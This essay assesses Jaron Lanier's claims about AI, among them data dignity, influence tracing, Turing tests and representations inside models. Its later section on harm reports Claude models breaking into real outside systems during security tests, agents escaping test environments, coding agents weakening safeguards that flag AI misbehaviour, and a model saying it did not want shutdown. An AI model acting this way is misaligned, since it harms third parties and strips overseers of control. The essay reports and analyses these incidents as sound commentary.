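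Lanier considered the fear of AI part of the same religion. A lot of charity in the technology world was going to nonprofits that try to stop AI from killing everyone. Lanier found these efforts "unintelligible" because he did not think AI was a thing. This doesn't follow. Corporations, which were on his own list of calves, are also made of people, and Lanier blamed them for making it harder to address climate change. If an aggregate of people can do damage that few of its members want, then showing that a language model is an aggregate of people's writing doesn't show that it is safe.

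### The Talmud and Wikipedia

The essay advised making technology more like the Talmud, the ancient collection of Jewish law and argument. Later generations added comments to the Talmud, and its page layout identifies each commentator, so a reader can see that a Babylonian rabbi and a medieval one disagreed. Lanier called the Talmud perhaps the first work to combine many people's contributions in this way, and a forerunner of Wikipedia and ChatGPT, except that it still shows who contributed what. Wikipedia's editors merge everyone's contributions into one voice, which gives readers "a perspective from nowhere". He noted that printed encyclopedias at least announced whose perspective they offered.

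Lanier explained the history in the second half of Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, a podcast conversation with Weyl and Taylor Black of Microsoft released in January 2026. He knew Wikipedia's founders and used to argue with them. Many people in computing then wanted everyone to use pseudonyms, so that a dissident under a harsh government could write safely. Lanier objected that turning people into "a mush" gives power to whoever owns the computer that runs it. He added that the Talmud's compilers kept its voices apart, even though writing was expensive in the ancient world and merging them would have been cheaper. He accepted some anonymity, as in secret ballots and money. Anonymous money may help people cooperate, because nobody can tell where a particular dollar has been.

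The comparison is a little unfair to Wikipedia, which keeps a public history of every edit, so a determined reader can find out which account wrote a sentence. Language models have no such history, and whether anyone can reconstruct one is a technical question. Lanier usually treats credit and payment together, but the Talmud's commentators got their names on the page and no royalties. An illustrator could likewise get full credit for an image and still lose the income.

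Lanier asked why people couldn't become "proud, recognized, and wealthy" by providing better and better examples for AI programs. He expected robots to do skilled manual work too, such as road repair. He thought the loss of work would be spiritual as well as economic, because a market society that doesn't value people economically doesn't value them in a profound way. If people had to sit around feeling useless and wait for the generosity of technology tycoons, he expected "an awful lot of smashing".

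### Death by insanity, March 2023

According to Stover (2023), in *Will AI make us crazy?*, Lanier told the Guardian in March that the real danger was that people would "use our technology to become mutually unintelligible". They would then lack the understanding and self-interest they need to survive, and would "die through insanity, essentially". Landymore, writing for Futurism, quoted him on how this might happen. He said AI lets people make fake news faster, more cheaply and on a greater scale, and "that combination is where we might see our extinction".

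This isn't quite a reversal of what he had written in January. Lanier's website links to an earlier Guardian interview, from November 2022, headlined "'Extinction is on the table'", so he had taken the possibility of extinction seriously before he called the nonprofits' work unintelligible. He doubted that a machine would decide to kill everyone, but thought people might do it themselves after losing their sense of what was real. *Oy, A.I.* makes a similar point when it discusses "reality collapse", the point at which faking a video costs less than going somewhere with a camera.

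In March, Lanier also credited chatbots with giving people more choice than earlier services had, because asking the same question again brings a different answer and the person has to judge between the two. Landymore quoted him as saying that this put "a bit more choice and discernment and humanity back" with the user.

### "There Is No A.I.", April 2023

Lanier's best-known statement of the period is *There Is No A.I.*, published in The New Yorker on April 20, 2023. According to the magazine's one-line summary, people can control the technology only once they "stop mythologizing it". That September he gave a talk about the essay at Berkeley, and UCTV's *Data Dignity and the Inversion of AI* (2023) describes its central idea as a figure/ground inversion. The term comes from drawings that a viewer can see either as a vase or as two faces. People usually see a model as a participant that collaborates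 with them. Lanier asked his audience to instead see the people who supplied the text and images as the participants, and the model as their way of collaborating.

In the first half of Beauty at Work's *The Promise and Peril of AI*, from December 2025, Lanier traced this inversion to a rivalry in the 1950s. In Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, a computer was a tangle of small devices that measure the world and one another, with people among them. Marvin Minsky, who had been Lanier's boss and mentor when Lanier was very young, belonged to the rival group that adopted the name "artificial intelligence" and pictured the computer as a thing in its own right. Minsky and Seymour Papert then wrote *Perceptrons*, a book proving that simple neural networks had mathematical limits, and funding for such networks dried up for decades. Today's models are neural networks, so Lanier thinks Minsky's side took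 over its rival's technology and kept its own philosophy. This explains the name well, but engineers can use a method without accepting the worldview of its first champions.

Lanier's practical proposal is data dignity. He and Weyl had used the term in a 2018 article for *Harvard Business Review*, before language models were famous. Applied to a model, it works like this:

1. Someone asks the model for a picture, an essay or some code, and it produces one.
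2. A separate calculation estimates which training examples had the most influence on that output. Lanier calls this provenance.
3. The user sees the result. If a chatbot has started to behave strangely, the explanation might be that it was parodying a soap opera or a piece of fan fiction.
4. If the output is valuable, the people whose contributions mattered most get paid.
5. Unions, guilds and professional groups gradually bring in more people.

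The fourth step is more modest than his 2013 proposal that networks pay everyone whose activity they used, however small the sum. NAB Amplify, a trade publication for broadcasters, quotes him as admitting that the system "wouldn't necessarily account for the billions of people" who had made ambient contributions. This avoids enormous numbers of tiny payments, but most of the money would at first go to a fairly small group of unusually influential writers, artists and programmers rather than to the broad middle class he had hoped to rebuild.

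NAB Amplify objected that people need collective bargaining power to have any value online, and that Lanier had left this out. The objection is partly unfair, since he mentions unions and guilds. But in his account they come later, to expand a system that already exists, and he doesn't explain who would make the companies start paying. A company that has already trained a model on someone's essays gains little by calculating what it owes them, so unless courts or legislators required payment, contributors, like the translators, would have to organize first. Lanier acknowledged that his proposal needed new policy as well as technical research. The policy looks harder to achieve, because the people who would benefit are more scattered than those who would pay.

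Digital Economy Dispatches, a newsletter that discussed *Oy, A.I.*, raised a different difficulty, which is that many users would rather have an answer they can use right away than spend time checking where it came from. This is a problem for the third step because a list of sources that nobody opens won't make AI less mysterious to anyone. It matters less for the fourth, since musicians collect royalties even when listeners never read the credits.

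### A tool and not a creature, May 2023

Lanier gave a longer explanation to Florence Read of UnHerd, a British online magazine, in May. He said a model could write an essay as if Descartes and Derrida had collaborated, and the result might be interesting, but he denied that the program represented any ideas. He wanted people to treat it as a tool, and used the Boeing 737 Max to show the danger of misrepresenting one. Two of these planes crashed after automatic flight-control software pushed their noses down. Lanier said the software itself was probably useful, and blamed the way Boeing had sold the plane, withheld information and trained pilots. He argued that a company similarly makes a disaster more likely when it tells people a chatbot is an intelligent companion they can date and trust.

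Boeing did fail its pilots, but the software was also badly designed. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and when that sensor gave a false reading, the software kept pushing the nose down. The example therefore doesn't support Lanier's conclusion that the malignancy is all in "the surrounding material". It suggests that people should check both the surroundings and the core technology.

Much of the interview was more enthusiastic than his earlier work. He loved the idea of computers "just getting more flexible", so that a colorblind person could ask a program to rearrange itself instead of putting up with the designer's choices. He also imagined two friends who disagree asking a model to combine their essays in twelve different ways, in case one version showed them some common ground. In 2000 his main complaint had been that software was rigid and people changed themselves to fit it.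 He now welcomed software that could adapt to people, though it came from the industry he accused of mythologizing.

When Read asked whether he was just comforting himself with a nicer description, Lanier replied that his was the more demanding one, because people who see a human collaboration have to find out who contributed what and fix it when it goes wrong, while those who believe in an alien mind can sit back in awe. He also called his view "equally valid", and said on Beauty at Work that there was "no absolute truth to one or the other". He likewise treats machine sentience as a matter of faith that people should settle by its consequences, much as he had with the circle of empathy.

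"There is no AI" is a much stronger claim than the one Lanier defends, which is that people do better if they talk as though there were no AI. That is a claim about results, and the best way to describe a model may depend on the task. Lanier tells Microsoft's customers to ask a model what has worked for other people instead of consulting it like an oracle, and says they get clearer answers. But someone who wants to know what a model will do with unsupervised access to a company's computers may learn less from knowing who wrote the training data than from watching what the program does.

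### The doomers and the pause letter

By May, Lanier was willing to say that the "doomerists" were not entirely wrong. "I'm not anti-doomist," he told UnHerd. He argued from the example of social media, whose very simple algorithms, he said, had made people slightly more vain, paranoid and irritable, which was enough to change politics and mental health. He said the new AI could do a worse version of the same thing, and "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". He added that people would be that stupid only if they believed too much in the software's intelligence.

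He leaves out most of the steps between irritable voters and extinction, and the last condition is doubtful. Someone who believes a forged video of a massacre usually has no idea that a program made it, so exaggerated respect for AI has nothing to do with the mistake. USC Annenberg's *Artificial Intelligence gets better when you turn it upside down*, a short statement of his view, has the same weakness. In it, Lanier says that deepfakes could do great harm, but only if people insist on mystifying AI. Demystifying it might help people prepare for forgeries, but it wouldn't stop anyone from making them.

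In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI laboratories in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Read said that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had signed it, but Altman had not, and in April he complained that the letter lacked technical nuance. Musk did sign it, as did Stuart Russell, who had answered Lanier in 2014.

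Lanier said he had not signed the letter because it "still mystified the technology" by treating it as a new alien entity. He asked how anyone could define harm or know which regulation would be good if that is what it is. One question in the letter was whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, so his description was fair. But another was whether people should let machines flood their channels of information with propaganda, which was Lanier's own fear, and the letter also called for systems to track where content came from. Regulators could also enforce a limit on training without agreeing on what a model is, by measuring how much computing power a company used. Lanier therefore had little reason to reject the pause, even though he had a reason to dislike the letter's language.

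Altman liked the New Yorker essay and told Lanier he mostly agreed with it. That suggests an AI company could accept Lanier's description of AI without changing much, though it would have to change much more to make the payments he proposed.

### From 2024 to 2026

Lanier has kept his description of AI and applied it to new subjects. His website lists the New Yorker essays "How to Picture A.I." (2024) and "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You" (2025), and an April 2025 article in *Nature* about the "dangerous fantasies" behind the pursuit of superintelligence. That month he told The Creative Process, an interview podcast, that he loved the use of AI to find new proteins for medicine. He objected to people treating their own technology as a new god, and repeated that the Turing test can't show whether the machine has become smarter or the person more machine-like.

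On Beauty at Work, Lanier disputed the claim that AI companies already have all the data they need to train a superintelligence. He argued that if people can still create valuable new data, there are forms of creativity nobody has foreseen, and the models will continue to need people. He worried about undergraduates who told him that life was pointless because AI would take over, and thought they would see a future for themselves if they understood that AI could bring jobs creating new kinds of data. His argument works for data that only people can supply, but it doesn't cover data that a program generates and checks by itself, as chess programs do when they learn by playing against themselves.

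Weyl disagreed with Lanier a little in the second half of the conversation. He cares more about diversity than about the uniqueness of human beings, and is open to finding value in nature and perhaps in machines. Lanier answered that nobody can define technology without saying who benefits from it. He told Beauty at Work that if people aren't the beneficiaries, the real beneficiary is the ego of whoever owns the biggest computer.

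In May 2026 he gave two long interviews. In one, the Foresight Institute's *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, he argued that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would be unstable, and that people should earn money from what they contribute to AI. He also proposed an approach to AI safety modeled on multi-factor authentication, which requires separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. This is a change from January 2023, when he could make no sense of other people's AI safety work. However, his own approach comes from ordinary computer security and doesn't depend on a theory of alien minds.

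The other interview was with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson on the StarTalk podcast. Pangambam S (2026), in *There Is No AI Really (It's Just People)*, records Lanier saying that Microsoft encourages him to criticize the company. The fullest account of his remarks on AI is in Boran (2026), *There is no AI, just a vast human collaboration*. Lanier again compared a model to Wikipedia, but said the model's contributors are less visible and far fewer of them volunteered. He said that if you open what people call the black box of a model, all you find is people, in the form of the data they made. He thought that problems with security, quality and hallucination (a model's confident false statements) would become manageable once engineers dealt with this human-made data.

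Hallucination is the hardest of these for Lanier to explain. When a model invents a court case, no person wrote that case, and a list of the real cases it resembles only partly explains the error. Lanier was more persuasive about the psychology of the people who build the models. He said that a highly paid young man who thinks he is the center of the universe will naturally think he is making God, and admitted he had been much the same at 20, among virtual reality engineers. It also amused him that chatbots now write fluent defenses of data dignity because they were trained on so much writing about it.

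In his latest reported remarks, Lanier again discussed social media. According to 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026), a Chinese-language report from early November based on foreign coverage, he used the phrase "addicted to addiction" and said that AI companies were repeating social media's mistakes. He also questioned whether chatbots are a new species, doubted the promise of enormous abundance, and urged the industry to look for chatbots that don't hook their users.

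In these statements, Lanier says little about programs that act for long periods on their own or programs that prove new mathematics, the two developments that would test his description hardest. No title on his website, where the dated entries run to May 2026, is about either one. His mash-up description covers what a model writes or draws, and he would need to add to it to explain what an agent does.

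## Which of Lanier's claims can be tested, and how have they fared?

Much of what Lanier says about AI is advice on how to describe it, which no experiment can refute. But he also made five claims about what machines would or could do that are definite enough to check. He hedged several of them, which affects how accurate they proved.

### Computers as engineers

In 2000 Lanier wrote that forecasts of cheap marvels from biotechnology and nanotechnology assumed computers would become "semi-autonomous, superintelligent, virtuoso engineers". He predicted that they would not if the next half century of software resembled the last, so his forecast runs until about 2050. He qualified it by saying he saw no evidence that faster chips could overcome the problems of software "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

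Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since told US securities regulators that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed to its codebase in September 2026. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024, according to a Chinese-language brief on the filing, 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026). Neither figure measures code quality. Lanier complained in 2000 that programs grow to fill whatever machine they run on, so he would hardly accept 45 times as much code as proof of better engineering.

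Finished tasks are a better measure, and OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how many research tasks the company's agents, programs that carry out many steps by themselves, complete with no human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October, and success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the improvement could come from better delegation.

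Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. Writing that code is close to what Lanier had in mind, since it has to be fast, reliable and compatible with the systems around it.

OpenAI's own researchers had mixed opinions of its agents. In The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), they complain about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". Asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured Anthropic's progress on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times its historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It thought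 AI assistance probably explained most of the speedup, though it had no controlled experiment to prove this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* objects that most such tests use narrow tasks where success is easy to verify, and reports two case studies of more open-ended research in which agents fell short.

Lanier was wrong about semi-autonomous engineers, which appeared in about half the time he allowed. But a system that fails at most of the serving code it attempts is still not a "virtuoso".

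He was also wrong about who would do the repairs. He expected people to spend their lives patching incompatible programs together, and wrote that "sleep-deprived individual human researchers" would keep moving biological data between them. The Rundown AI describes Claude diagnosing, repairing and testing a broken data pipeline at Anthropic, then asking an engineer whether to deploy the fix. Lanier could say that neural networks trained on huge amounts of data were the intellectual achievement he had allowed for, but they were not entirely unforeseen, since Kurzweil had pointed to them in his reply.

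### The Turing test prize

The manifesto predicted that the cash prize in an official annual Turing test would "certainly be won sometime in the coming years". This was the Loebner Prize, set up in 1990 by the American businessman Hugh Loebner. Judges typed messages to hidden people and programs, and the most humanlike program each year won a bronze medal and a small sum. Loebner also offered $25,000 for a program that could pass for human in text, and $100,000 for one that could also do it with sound and images. Nobody won either of these larger prizes. Loebner died in 2016, and the contest last ran in 2019, three years before ChatGPT came out.

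So the forecast failed as Lanier worded it, but programs did eventually pass the Turing test. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported the best test so far in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Each judge spent five minutes in two simultaneous text conversations, one with a person and one with a program, then had to say which was the person. A program that nobody could tell from a human would be judged the person half the time. Undergraduates and paid online participants played just over a thousand games.

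| Program | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a character | 21% |

Lanier asked whether the machine had become smarter or the judge less smart. The results for ELIZA help answer this, because the program mostly turns a person's statements back into questions and contains nothing anyone would call intelligence. The same judges, also given five minutes, chose the human over ELIZA about three times in four, so they hadn't simply lost the ability to recognize a person. But the nearly sixty-year-old program was still chosen over a live human in almost a quarter of its games, which suggests that five minutes with an ordinary judge is not a demanding test.

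The effect of the character makes it even harder to treat a pass as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 doubled its score when Jones and Bergen told it to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. The same model did better by seeming less like an expert.

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that the popular version of the Turing test "went whooshing by" and that daily life went on much as before. Lanier had predicted something like this. He thought the annual Turing test contest distracted from the small ways people give in to bad software every day. Chatbots passing the test has not persuaded most people to treat them as persons.

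### How much the AI matters to the harm

In a 2014 thought experiment about killer drones, Lanier said the AI component would be "only ambiguously there and of little importance", though he was judging by the algorithms of the time.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model had been told in its instructions that it was in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

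On Lanier's reading, the connection was the actuator, and people supplied it. They also gave the model false information about where it was. Without the connection, the same attack by the same model would have harmed nobody. The law seems to treat such cases in much the same way. EconoTimes reports that California has named OpenAI as the defendant in a lawsuit over at least 80 incidents in which the company's agents escaped from testing environments.

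Anthropic itself puts more weight on the models' behavior. It judged that behavior misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done. A careful human tester given the same false story would have stopped on noticing that the target might belong to a stranger. The misconfiguration made the incident possible, but the models' conduct determined the outcome. Lanier's thought experiment did not allow for such differences in conduct.

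Both readings are true, but they call for different fixes. If the problem is the connection, engineers should check their network settings, but that won't help much when a company gives an agent access on purpose. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that two of its internal coding agents, working on the company's own systems, had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behavior by AI. Lanier's phrase "of little importance" no longer holds. His separate claim, that people remain responsible for what their machines do, still holds, and it may matter more now that the machines do more.

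### Ideas inside the model

Lanier told UnHerd in 2023 that the GPT programs "don't actually represent ideas" and that there is "no fundamental representation inside these things". He said a program that blended two essays was doing "the dumb math of combining words as they appeared, in order, in context".

Researchers can check this by looking inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The sentence doesn't mention Texas, but the researchers found a pattern of internal activity representing Texas that became active between the question and the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento.

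That swap is important because changing the pattern changed the answer in the way that changing the idea would. A pattern that merely accompanied talk of Texas would be weak evidence, since researchers can find many correlations in a network with billions of parameters. The team also asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. It used many of the same internal patterns for smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, which combining words in the order they appeared would not produce.

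The method has limits. Lindsey and colleagues traced the steps in a simplified copy of the model before testing them on the original, and found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Still, a few clear cases can refute a claim that there are no representations at all.

Lanier could reply that a pattern standing for Texas is not an idea of Texas, because an idea has to mean something to someone. But he said in the same interview that "we don't know what an idea is". If so, he cannot know that the model lacks ideas. He can say only that nobody knows whether it has them. That weaker claim gives much less support to his conclusion that policy should ignore whatever is going on inside the model.

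Lanier also rejected the idea that AI could surpass human ability, calling it "silly because it's made of human abilities" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Jaron Lanier Interview With The Guardian*). He compared AI to a car, which goes faster than a runner without anyone saying that it has become a better runner.

Mathematics offers a good test, because a proof is either right or wrong whoever finds it. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* numbers add up to zero. A simple method takes about *n*² steps, and for decades computer scientists assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They made a similar assumption about finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network, where a simple method takes about *n*³ steps. In October 2026, Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams refuted both assumptions in a paper on truly subquadratic 3SUM,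 lowering the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Vassilevska Williams said in a note on the write-up that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Alman then simplified and strengthened.

The gain in speed is tiny, about one percent for a list of a million numbers, even if the new method has no extra overhead. The result matters because theorists had used the two assumptions to argue that many other problems were hard, and those arguments now need another basis.

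This result refutes Lanier's inference. The model learned from mathematics that people had written, but so does every mathematician, and nobody concludes that students can't surpass their teachers. He could fairly call the proof a collaboration between the people whose work the model learned from and the two people who improved the proof, but none of the work it learned from contained the proof. His car comparison also weakens his argument. A car is faster than a runner whether or not it is a better runner, and a mathematician competing with the model to prove a theorem would care which of them proved it first.

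### Tracing outputs back to people

Lanier also told UnHerd that engineers could explain what a model does "by tracing it back to its human origins". His data dignity proposal depends on such tracing, because nobody can pay the most important contributors without knowing who they are.

The obvious way to measure what one document contributed would be to remove it, train the model again and see what changed. Training a large model costs far too much to do that for every document, so researchers estimate the answer. A common method, called influence functions, works like this:

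1. Take the output and calculate how the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, would have to shift to make it more likely. Call this direction *g*(output).
2. Calculate the same thing for a training example, *g*(example).
3. Compare the two, allowing for the fact that the model is more sensitive to changes in some parameters than in others. A matrix *H* records that sensitivity, and the score is *g*(output)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(example).
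4. A high positive score means that training on the example probably made the output more likely. A negative one means it probably made it less likely.

*H* is far too large to calculate exactly for a language model, so the scores rely on further approximations. Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic still got the method to work on models of up to 52 billion parameters, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). When a model said that it didn't want anyone to shut it down, the passages with the most influence on the largest model included science fiction about machines that behave like people. This is very close to Lanier's suggestion that a strange chatbot might be parodying a soap opera. In smaller models, the top passages often just shared a phrase with the output. Influence was also spread over a great many passages, which is a problem for any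 plan to pay only three or four people for an output.

Tyler Chang and colleagues found a different difficulty in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025). They traced facts through the training data of an 8-billion-parameter model. A traditional keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a fact, but their method was better at finding passages that affected the model's answer, and these were often different passages. Anyone designing a payment system would have to decide whether to reward the reporter who established a fact or someone whose phrasing happened to push the model toward it.

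The Allen Institute for AI offers a simpler tool, which Jiacheng Liu and colleagues describe in *OLMoTrace* (2025). It takes seconds to search trillions of words and word fragments in the training text and show a user where phrases from a model's answer appear word for word. It works only because the institute publishes its training data. A match doesn't prove that the model got the phrase from that document.

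At least one payment scheme uses attribution. In September 2025 Stim, the Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, began offering a license that lets AI companies train on its members' music. The license requires them to use software from a company called Sureel to trace generated songs back to the works that influenced them. But a much larger payment, the $1.5 billion Anthropic agreed to in 2025 to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, came to about $3,000 a book regardless of how much a model had learned from it.

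Lanier was right, earlier than most people, that a model's output can be traced to its training data. So far, though, researchers can only estimate how much each work contributed, and the estimates are hard to audit. A songwriter who suspects a radio station of underpaying can count the plays, but one who disputes an influence score can't check it by retraining the model without the song.

### Whether the belief does harm

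None of these results settles whether a machine has experiences. A model could prove theorems and contain a good representation of Texas without experiencing anything. Lanier has said since 2000 that no measurement can decide the matter, and the evidence on capability does not contradict him.

Lanier defends his own answer as a faith that has good effects, and the claim that it has good effects can be tested. "When we demote computers, we can use them better," he told UnHerd. If he is right, people who regard AI as a being should use it less well than people who don't.

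Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming came close to testing this in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025). They asked 410 people to what extent they thought a language model had various mental states, then had them make decisions they could revise after seeing a model's advice. People who thought the model was intelligent took more of its advice. People who thought it was conscious did not take more, and those who thought it had feelings and other experiences tended to take slightly less.

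Lanier fears that people who see a mind in the machine will defer to it. In this experiment, however, deference was associated with thinking the machine was smart, which someone can believe without thinking it is alive. Lanier usually treats these two beliefs as one. And deferring makes sense when a model is right more often than the person using it.

The evidence on companionship is more favorable to Lanier. In 2025 researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used a chatbot for four weeks. The heaviest users tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and people who saw the chatbot as a possible friend were more likely to experience bad effects. However, the researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, not people's beliefs about what a chatbot is, and people who were already lonely may have been more likely to see it as a friend.

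A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell half the participants that they were consulting an intelligent colleague and the other half that they were searching a blend of other people's work. They could then give everyone the same answers, including some errors, and count how many errors each half caught.
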